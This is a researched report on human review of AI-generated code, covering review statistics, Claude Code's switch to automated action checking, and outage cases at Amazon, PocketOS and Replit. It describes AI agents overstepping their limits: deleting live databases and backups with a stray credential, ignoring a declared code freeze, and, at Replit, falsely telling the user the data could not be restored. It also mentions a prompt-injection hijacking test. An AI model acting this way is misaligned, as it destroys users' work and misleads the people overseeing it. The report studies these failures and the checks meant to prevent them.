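But a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The equivalent in the invoice office would be a count of the payments the company had recovered, which would leave out any duplicate payment that nobody noticed.

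Programmers also often repair a fault by writing more code. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records of the underlying problems, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. The number of reverts can also grow while their share stays stable, and reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level.

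Other kinds of damage take longer to appear. Code can work today and still be so complicated that nobody can change it safely next year. Reviewing is also one way programmers learn how their colleagues' code works. The study found no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain. It also describes the company as close to an ideal case for AI, since it had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. The gains were small and uncertain in its older code, so a company with mostly old systems might get less output from a similar order.

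### Who reviews public code

Many changes to open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, also show little sign of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, agents alone had reviewed another 23 per cent, and only 16 per cent showed any human involvement. The true share with human involvement may be higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. The figures cover proposals, so they don't show how much unreviewed code ended up in use.

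*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked only at merged changes in public AI research and development projects. The amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. The paper treats this as a sign of declining attention, but comments per thousand lines also fall when code becomes wordier, even if reviewers do as much as before.

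In the pooled figures, humans reviewed changes with signs of AI use at a different rate from other changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may have produced it. The weighted result fits the pattern at He's company, where review did not depend much on whether AI had written the code.

When people do review AI-generated code, it can take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found extra delay but no extra rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also describes a study in which people were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. A project's records could count both as human participation,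 but someone who has spent an hour telling an agent what to write may find it hard to notice that the whole approach is wrong.

### Do targets discourage checking?

An engineer at He's company who spent an hour reviewing a colleague's pull request added nothing to their own total. A quick approval helped the colleague's total and left time for more coding. As one would expect under such a target, engineers approved more and commented less.

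One would expect the same from people whose workload had doubled without any target. The whole company received the order on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not try to estimate the order's separate effect on review. They did test whether engineers had inflated their output. Pull requests per developer rose by only about 10 per cent at the time of the order, and the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting up work to raise the count would have made changes smaller. These tests suggest that engineers didn't cheat on the target, but they didn't measure how reviewers spent their time.

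There is even less direct evidence about targets for AI use and about performance ratings. He and colleagues mention that Shopify asks about AI use in its employee reviews and that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Neither Wiles nor He compared people who had a usage target with similar people who didn't, so it is only a plausible guess that people check less under such policies. He and colleagues also cite interviews in which other researchers found a "productivity pressure paradox": managers who raised expectations without giving staff time to learn the tools undermined the gains they wanted. That finding is about learning to use AI, so applying it to review requires a further inference.

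The experiment with ALEX-3 offers some direct evidence that incentives affect checking. Before the researchers introduced the tickets, they asked managers whether they wanted a free additional reviewer. In the AI tool group, 97 per cent said yes. Only 46 per cent did once an unnecessary request could lose them tickets, even though a necessary one would earn them the same number. By the game's rules, about four in ten of the managers who then submitted their work made the wrong choice. People may accept a free offer without much thought, so the drop may overstate how many really wanted help. But it suggests that an employer who makes staff justify a second look will get fewer requests and lose some that were needed.

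Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Suppose that reading an invoice file properly costs a clerk $1 more in effort than skimming it, and that the company pays a bonus for each harmful error caught. A clerk who catches half of the errors finds one in every 4,000 files, so the bonus would have to be $4,000 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI made half as many errors, the bonus would have to be $8,000, and the clerk would have to read carefully for months between payments.

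He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. They also warn that a number stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which applies to reviews too. A company that rewarded engineers for the number of changes they reviewed would have rewarded every silent approval, and one that counted comments would probably get more comments, even if nobody read the code more carefully.

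## What happened when approving each action stopped being the default?

Claude Code is an AI agent that Anthropic sells to programmers. It edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and some commands can delete work, publish private data or change a system that customers are using. The product originally guarded against this by asking first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* described the default in March 2026 as requiring the user to approve every file change and command. The agent sent a permission prompt, a message asking a person to approve one action, and waited for the answer.

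Since August 2026, most new sessions have started in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It lets most of them go ahead and blocks those it classes as too risky. In the invoice example, this would be like replacing the clerk's release button with a program that stops suspicious payments and releases the rest. Anthropic also published figures on how people had used the old approval prompts, so readers can compare the human check with its replacement.

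### How the default changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated check in March 2026 as a trial that Team plan customers could switch on. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published the same month, said the check would be a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all their approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. Anthropic meant it for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort.

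Auto mode became the default five months later. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it, although some got a one-time offer to switch.

In August, enterprise customers still had to opt in to auto mode, and Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. According to Anthropic's changelog, the switch came on 28 September, when auto mode became the default for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor "on every plan and provider" unless someone had configured a different mode. Administrators can make manual approval the default again or disable auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions that customers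 run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms still start with manual approval if they use an older model that auto mode doesn't support there.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. Anthropic's *Release notes* list no such change for Enterprise plans up to 30 November, but they also omit the October change for the other plans, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that the Enterprise default stayed the same.

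Other companies were moving in the same direction. OpenAI wanted most of its own workflows to need no further permissions, and Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, launched an automatic reviewer. Gomes and McPeak wrote in *Auto-review* that Cursor did this because people stop reading approval prompts carefully after enough repetition.

### Ninety-seven approvals in every hundred

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March it had put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many routine requests start approving them without reading them. A developer could face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

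The approval rate alone can't show whether people are checking the commands they approve. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads each one closely will also approve 97. The number of refusals doesn't show how much protection the prompts gave, either. One user might refuse the three commands that would have done damage, while another refuses three harmless ones and approves the damaging ones. Both have an approval rate of 97 per cent, and only someone who knows which commands were dangerous can tell them apart.

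Claude Code can research a task and write a plan before it changes anything. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. A developer can judge from a plan whether the agent has understood the job, which may be hard to tell from a single command. But rejecting a plan doesn't always mean the user has caught a harmful error. The option for declining one is "No, keep planning", according to Anthropic's documentation, and it lets the user say what to change, so the 39 per cent includes people who simply preferred another approach.

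Many users had stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking, and many of those rules covered almost anything. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so fatigued that they were bypassing the checks entirely.

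These figures are better evidence that the old default was failing than the approval rate is, because a prompt that never appears can't stop anything. Some of those sessions may have been safe, though, because users may have been following Anthropic's documentation, which recommends working without prompts only in isolated environments, where an agent can do little damage.

When auto mode became the default in August, users who had never chosen a setting, and so still received prompts, moved to it automatically. Users who had saved "no prompts" as a setting, and so had no check, kept that setting unless they accepted the offer to switch. In March, Anthropic had recommended auto mode mainly to people who had given up on prompts, but the new default also took prompts away from people who may have been reading them.

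### Watching instead of approving

Some users had already moved from approving actions to watching the agent. In a study from early 2026, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints, Anthropic compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rose with experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

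Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they want to correct it. If this is right, the approval rate understates how much people oversee the agent, because someone who approves everything may still stop it when it goes wrong.

The Decoder was more sceptical, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, users interrupt only 9 turns in every 100. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, so people could be interrupting more often per turn but no more often per action. Users interrupt to add a detail or change their minds as well as to prevent harm, and the study's interruption rate doesn't separate these reasons. Watching an agent instead of approving each action is easier to justify when little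 can go wrong, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible.

The agent's questions also brought people back into the work. As tasks became more complex, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, Digital Watch reports. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep going without such questions unless the user's request depends on them, according to Anthropic's documentation. The new default therefore removes most approval prompts and probably also makes the agent ask for directions less often.

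A question protects the user only if the agent waits for an answer. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026), a developer's account of a 1 July release, describes a 60-second timer on the agent's requests for direction. If nobody answered in time, the agent could carry on. The post also reports that in September Anthropic set the opposite default for prompts about dangerous deletions in auto mode, so the product now blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

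### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people stop. The testers took part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

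The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

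A person adds protection only by stopping commands that the automated check would let through. The testers stopped 6 of those 116 commands. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. A company that already has the check should use that gain of 0.6 percentage points in the break-even rule, rather than the 13.6 per cent that people caught on their own.

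The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused 14.6 per cent of the commands it blocked but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. In other tests, Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, have found harmful actions that the check missed.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. The announcement doesn't say whether the researchers randomised when the command appeared. If they didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve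 commands from the start.

Fatigue can't explain the whole result either, because even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. People in the emissions experiment caught most of the wrong digits, but checking was their only task. The testers also had to produce code, and Parasuraman and Manzey link competing tasks of this kind to complacency.

### Careful review was not in the comparison

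The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing by approving a destructive command. A developer who could lose a week's work may check commands more carefully. Knowing they were in a study could have made the testers more alert, or led them to assume that an odd command was part of the exercise. Earlier research found weaker automation bias among specialists doing realistic work, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for developers using their own code, but this experiment can't show by how much.

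Anthropic also didn't test people whose job was to review. Its stated aim was to find out whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". A fairer test of human review would include people who see five requests a day instead of a hundred, know that their job is to look for danger, and get a plain explanation of what each command will do. If such a reviewer stopped half of the 116 commands that the check allowed, the combined catch rate would rise to 94.5 per cent. The experiment supports removing a flood of prompts, but it doesn't show that a careful reviewer would catch nothing the check missed.

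The announcement also does not give the number of harmless commands that the testers and the check refused during the experiment. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands but made the agent useless. In March, however, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the check had wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees' sessions. The check's high catch rate therefore probably does not come from indiscriminate blocking.

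### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real work, though the comparison was less fair. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 per cent, and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

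Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't. They may have been more skilled or had better-organised projects, which would make the check look more effective than it was. They may also have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, which would make the check look less effective. Anthropic could have avoided this uncertainty by assigning users to each mode at random.

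The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would look safer in the published figures even though more of its flagged sessions involved serious harm. This reversal would require a flagging rate more than 2.6 times as high in auto mode. There is no particular reason to expect so large a difference, but the announcement doesn't give the rates.

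Anthropic wrote that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but one of its main tests had no human reviewers. In that test, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack the agent by hiding malicious instructions in material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But with the safeguards off, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all the resistance. The test is therefore little evidence of whether people would have done better or worse than the automated check.

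Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Claude Code, commissioned the experiment and analysed the session data. Its announcement promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours on large tasks, which gives customers more reason to use its models. But a default that damaged customers' databases would hurt its business, and Anthropic published enough detail to show how little the testers added and where the comparison might fail. Its figures are useful evidence about its own product, though they would be more persuasive if an independent group got similar results with developers working on their own code.

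### Where a person still decides

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business and its customers depend on. In its current documentation, the company recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

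The new default makes this advice easier to miss. A developer who forgets to choose a mode now gets very few prompts, where before they got too many, so they have to recognise a high-stakes task and switch to manual approval before the agent makes the change. Those who forget still have some protection. According to Anthropic's documentation, the check should by default block releases to live systems and stop the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

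An organisation can also name particular tools that always require a person's approval, even in auto mode. The company in the invoice example could let its agent read, compare and draft without interruption but still require the clerk to approve every transfer or change of bank details. The clerk would get fewer prompts, each about a decision that someone had judged important enough to need a person's approval.

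Plans let users intervene earlier. Users already reject many of them, and rejecting one can prevent a series of unwanted actions. But new sessions don't start by asking for a plan unless someone has chosen that setting. Once the user approves a plan, the first option is normally to carry it out in auto mode, so the user may not be asked to approve anything else before the agent finishes.

Some teams now do most of their checking after the agent finishes. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests to review by morning, while an Adobe team uses auto mode to send its engineers finished changes to pages on its website. A reviewer can still reject the code before it enters the shared program, but cannot undo some of the agent's other actions, such as sending a confidential file outside the company. Reviewers may also have more to read.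 Anthropic says Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers did not write more comments when the number of pull requests rose.

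## What do incident reports show about missing or bypassed checks?

Public accounts of failures at Amazon, at a small company called PocketOS and on the coding platform Replit are detailed enough to show which checks were in place and why they didn't prevent the harm. A company deciding which human checks to keep can learn more by asking what could have stopped the mistake before it took effect than by asking whether to blame the AI or the person using it, though much of the argument about these cases has been over blame.

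### Amazon's push for AI

In November 2025 Amazon steered its engineers towards Kiro, an AI coding agent it had released that July. It told them in a memo that it did not plan to support additional third-party coding tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's online shop, co-signed the memo and four months later was leading a review of the shop's outages.

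Amazon also set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon did not go as far as Shopify, because neither the memo nor the target required anyone to justify using a person. The target also looks easy to meet, since a developer who asked an AI one question a week would presumably count. Nobody had to let an agent change a live system to meet it.

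### The interruption in December 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, has a service called Cost Explorer that shows customers their spending. In mid-December 2025 it failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool, make some changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said the tool deleted the environment it was working in and rebuilt it.

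Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

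Several checks could have stopped the change. Kiro asks for permission before it acts unless the user has configured it otherwise. The public accounts do not make clear whether the engineer approved this action or had already allowed Kiro to act without asking, but either way one person's consent was enough. A colleague would normally have had to approve such a change as well, but the Financial Times reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval in this case.

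Limits on the engineer's account should also have restricted what Kiro could do. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Kiro had the same permissions because AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users. In the invoice office, this would be like letting the agent use the login of a clerk who can release payments of any size. The company's rules might still require two signatures on a large payment, but the bank's system would send the money without the second.

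Amazon is right that an account with too much access is dangerous whoever uses it. But an engineer working by hand has to think of deleting a live system before doing it, whereas an agent given a general instruction to fix a problem may choose deletion without anyone suggesting it. Excess access that has done no harm for years can therefore become dangerous when an agent gets it, which is a reason to check access rights before giving them to agents, even if agents make no more mistakes than people do.

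Afterwards AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access should require peer review whether or not AI is doing the work. A colleague outside the task, with time to read the request, would have been more likely to question the change. They might still have approved it, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands.

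The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident, in which engineers let another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told the technology site GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*). Amazon therefore disputed that the incident affected AWS, but did not dispute that it happened.

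### The online shop in March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times. Business Insider obtained internal documents about two of them, and NDTV summarises its findings.

On 2 March Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Amazon's AI tool Q helped trigger the fault, which caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders to a different fault. An engineer or team had changed the live system without using the formal process for documenting and approving changes.

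The 5 March outage happened after Amazon's systems let a change go live without going through the company's approval process. NDTV's summary doesn't link that change to AI or explain why the process was skipped. The most damaging failure of the week may therefore have had nothing to do with AI. It is still good evidence that an approval step protects a company only if nobody can bypass it.

Amazon accepts that an AI tool played a part in only one incident, probably the one on 2 March. By its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer stood between the AI and the live system but made a commission error, as some of the doctors in the Pakistani trial did.

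Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI", while the internal documents listed Q as a contributor. If both describe the same incident, the two accounts match on most of what happened and differ on which part to call the cause. The engineer would probably not have made the change without the bad advice, and a better limit on how far one change could spread would have reduced the damage.

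### What Amazon denied and what it left alone

News organisations also reported that Amazon responded to the outages by requiring engineers to get more approvals. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) and *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) include several of these reports along with the company's replies.

| Point in dispute | What reporters found | Amazon's reply |
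|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | A briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 (Financial Times) | One of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| The wording of the briefing | Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting (Financial Times, CNBC) | Not addressed in its public post |
| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Financial Times) | False |
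| Extra review of critical systems | Two people must review each change to about 335 systems, for 90 days (Business Insider) | Not addressed in its public post |
| The meeting | A mandatory "deep dive" into the outages (Financial Times) | A routine weekly meeting |

Some of these statements are compatible. Amazon's reply about AI covers outages from one week, while the briefing covered a pattern over several months. Amazon could also truthfully deny making a special rule for engineers who use AI if its new rule applied to every change on the critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* includes a statement in which Amazon rejects the claim about senior sign-off but does not deny the 90-day programme.

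Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims, but doesn't list them, so the senior sign-off rule is best treated as disputed. The evidence for the wider tightening of reviews is better, because CNBC and Business Insider both quoted internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. According to CNBC, he also acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for using generative AI.

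Under the 90-day programme, engineers had to get two reviews, document each change in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some using AI agents and some using fixed rules. Amazon was adding human and automated checks at the same time, so even a sharp fall in outages would not show how much the human reviewers had contributed.

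The break-even rule helps explain why a company might limit such a programme to its critical systems. Suppose an extra review costs $100 and each lost order costs Amazon $1, which is a guess, since some customers will have ordered later. An outage like the one on 5 March would then cost $6.3 million, so the review would pay for itself if it prevented one such outage in every 63,000 changes. But the same review of an internal tool with 50 users could easily cost more than it saved.

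### Counting AI use after the outages

Amazon kept measuring how much AI its engineers used after the March outages. It told staff that their usage would not affect performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). An internal leaderboard called KiroRank ranked employees by their AI use. 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reports that some deliberately inflated their figures, including one whose managers had complained about the employee's low AI use.

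Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May 2026, saying it had achieved its purpose. Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to the Miami Herald. The company replaced the token count with a measure of AI-assisted code that goes into use. This gives engineers less reason to waste tokens, but a change could presumably still count in full even if its reviewer barely read it.

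In October Amazon's senior engineers went further, in a memo that called measures such as token use, AI adoption and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" (published by Terkowitz, 2026, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They warned that turning these measures into targets could raise costs and make code more complicated. They preferred to judge people by long-term results, though they conceded that such results arrive late and are hard to measure. They also acknowledged that the flawed measures had so far correlated with the results Amazon wanted, and urged engineers not yet using AI to start as soon as possible.

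Amazon also had trouble checking its spending on AI. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a failed deployment of Anthropic's Claude cost the company $1.8 million, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. That is roughly $12,000 a day. The individual charges may not have looked alarming, so a person approving each one might have let them all through. An automatic spending limit, or a monthly comparison of the bill with the budget, would be better suited to catching this kind of error.

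### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS runs a software platform for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backup in nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservation records and new sign-ups, and its founder, Jeremy Crane, was still working to restore the service 30 hours later. Crane described the incident in a post on X and in an interview for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026).

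The Cursor agent, which used a model from Anthropic, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a problem with its login details stopped it. It tried to solve the problem by deleting some stored data, using a credential it found in an unrelated file. That credential gave it full control over PocketOS's account with Railway, the company that hosted the data. The storage had the same name in the test and live environments, and the deletion reached the live one.

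Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but these were only instructions, like the approval requirement that some agents ignored in the Bank-World tests. Railway's system accepted the credential and carried out the deletion. According to Crane, the system had no confirmation step and did not restrict the credential to the test environment.

He was at his computer during the deletion, which put him "on the loop" as a supervisor, but nobody can notice a deletion, understand it and stop it in nine seconds. A person has to decide on an action this fast beforehand or be able to reverse it afterwards.

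A confirmation step would have helped only if the request had gone to a person, because an agent holding a credential with full control might have answered "yes" itself. A delay before permanent deletion would have given Crane time to act, and a backup that the credential could not access would have let him recover the data even if he had been asleep.

This account comes from PocketOS's founder, Crane, who had reason to stress his suppliers' faults. He wrote that PocketOS had set up the agent as the vendors recommend. But the credential was in PocketOS's own files, so the company could probably have provided some of the missing protection itself. His account focuses on the missing checks and describes none added later.

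### A written freeze at Replit

Replit sells a coding agent that lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, while the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent, it deleted data from a live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, and had told the agent not to make changes without permission. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the software did not enforce it.

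Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had wrongly told him this would not work.

Replit responded by separating the development and live databases rather than asking Lemkin to approve every action. The agent can no longer access live data during development, so the user doesn't have to spot a dangerous request among dozens of harmless ones. The separation doesn't cover the later decision to publish a change, where a human check may still be worthwhile.

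### Five ways for a check to fail

None of these accounts shows an organisation abolishing a check and then suffering the harm it used to prevent. An AI-first policy could remove a check openly, but the checks in these accounts failed in other ways.

| What happened to the check | Case | Why it did not stop the harm | Protection added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by policy | None of these cases | – | – |
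| Bypassed | Amazon's shop, 5 March 2026 | A change went live outside the approval process | Two reviews, documentation and automated checks for critical systems |
| Made void by excess access | AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The agent had an engineer's overly broad permissions and needed no second approval | Mandatory peer review and staff training |
| Made void by excess access | PocketOS, April 2026 | A stray credential gave the agent full control | None described |
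| Never existed | PocketOS, April 2026 | No confirmation before permanent deletion | None described |
| Never existed | Replit, July 2025 | Nothing enforced the code freeze or kept the agent away from live data | Separate databases and a planning mode |
| In place, but the person followed wrong advice | Amazon's shop, probably 2 March 2026 | The engineer trusted an AI's reading of an old wiki | Updated internal guidance, and the same 90-day programme |

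The Cost Explorer case is the hardest to classify. The Financial Times reported that engineers normally needed a colleague's approval, but that the engineers in this case, who were using Kiro, did not. AWS may have decided to exempt engineers using Kiro, which would put the case in the top row, or the account may have been badly configured, as Amazon says.

Each kind of failure needs a different fix. Adding a reviewer to a process that engineers can skip does little for Amazon, and a more attentive founder would have made little difference at PocketOS. When a person is in place but follows the AI's bad advice, correcting the AI's sources or releasing changes to a few customers at a time may work better than requiring approval from a second person who will read the same advice.

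### Did an order to use AI cause any of this?

None of these accounts shows that an organisation's instruction to use AI caused a failure. PocketOS was a small company whose founder chose the agent himself, and Lemkin was trying out a product. Their losses show that checks can be missing even without an AI-first policy.

More evidence suggests a connection at Amazon. The Cost Explorer interruption came about a month after the memo promoting Kiro, and the Financial Times said the shop outages involved the tools Amazon had been pressing its engineers to adopt. According to NDTV's account of the Business Insider documents, AI had let engineers release more code, which caused problems for the usual review process. This resembles the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviewers' workloads doubled.

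The most telling evidence is that Treadwell, four months after co-signing a memo promoting an AI tool, reportedly wrote that the safeguards for such tools were incomplete. Amazon appears to have encouraged widespread use before it had settled how to control it. But this does not show that the memo or the 80 per cent target caused a particular outage. To show that, an investigator would have to find that an engineer used AI, gave it more freedom or skipped a review because of the pressure to adopt it.

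Treadwell dated the run of incidents to the third quarter of 2025, before the November memo, so the memo can't have started it. Pressure to use AI may have begun earlier, though.

Layoffs may also have contributed. Roytburg reports that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. This may have left fewer people to review changes, or fewer who knew how the company's older systems worked. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, points out that mandatory peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. If layoffs did contribute, that would matter to any company whose AI-first policy also limits hiring, but none of the reports separates their effect from that of AI.

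Skipped checks are common elsewhere too. SonarSource, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,100 developers for a report published in January 2026. TechTarget reports that 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. James Andersen, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster were giving AI too much latitude. That fits the idea that demands for speed weaken checks, but an output target could create the same pressure even if AI wasn't mentioned.

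### What a list of failures leaves out

People report an agent's failures far more often than its uneventful successes, so a collection of incidents can't show how often agents do harm. Two outages would be alarming if agents had made 1,000 changes to live systems, but much less so if they had made 10 million. The public doesn't know how many changes Amazon's agents made. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It is one of the few organisations with the records to test this, but it would have to publish the numbers of mistakes and changes for both AI-assisted and manual work.

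You also couldn't tell from the total number of incidents how well people were checking. Suppose one company's agents propose 1,000 harmful actions in a year and its reviewers stop 90 per cent of them, leaving 100 incidents. Another company's agents propose only 125, but its reviewers stop just 20 per cent, which also leaves 100. The second company's reviewers are far worse, yet its incident log could look the same. To tell the companies apart, someone has to record the harmful actions that reviewers stopped as well as those they let through.

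Public reports don't reliably show how often AI-related failures happen. Quinn doubts that Amazon's outages were unusual in number or severity, and notes that AWS normally publishes a short notice about an ordinary outage. Reporters and readers take more interest when AI may be responsible, which makes such failures look more common than they are. But many small failures never become public. No customer asked Amazon about the Cost Explorer interruption, and most people know of it only because employees talked to a newspaper.

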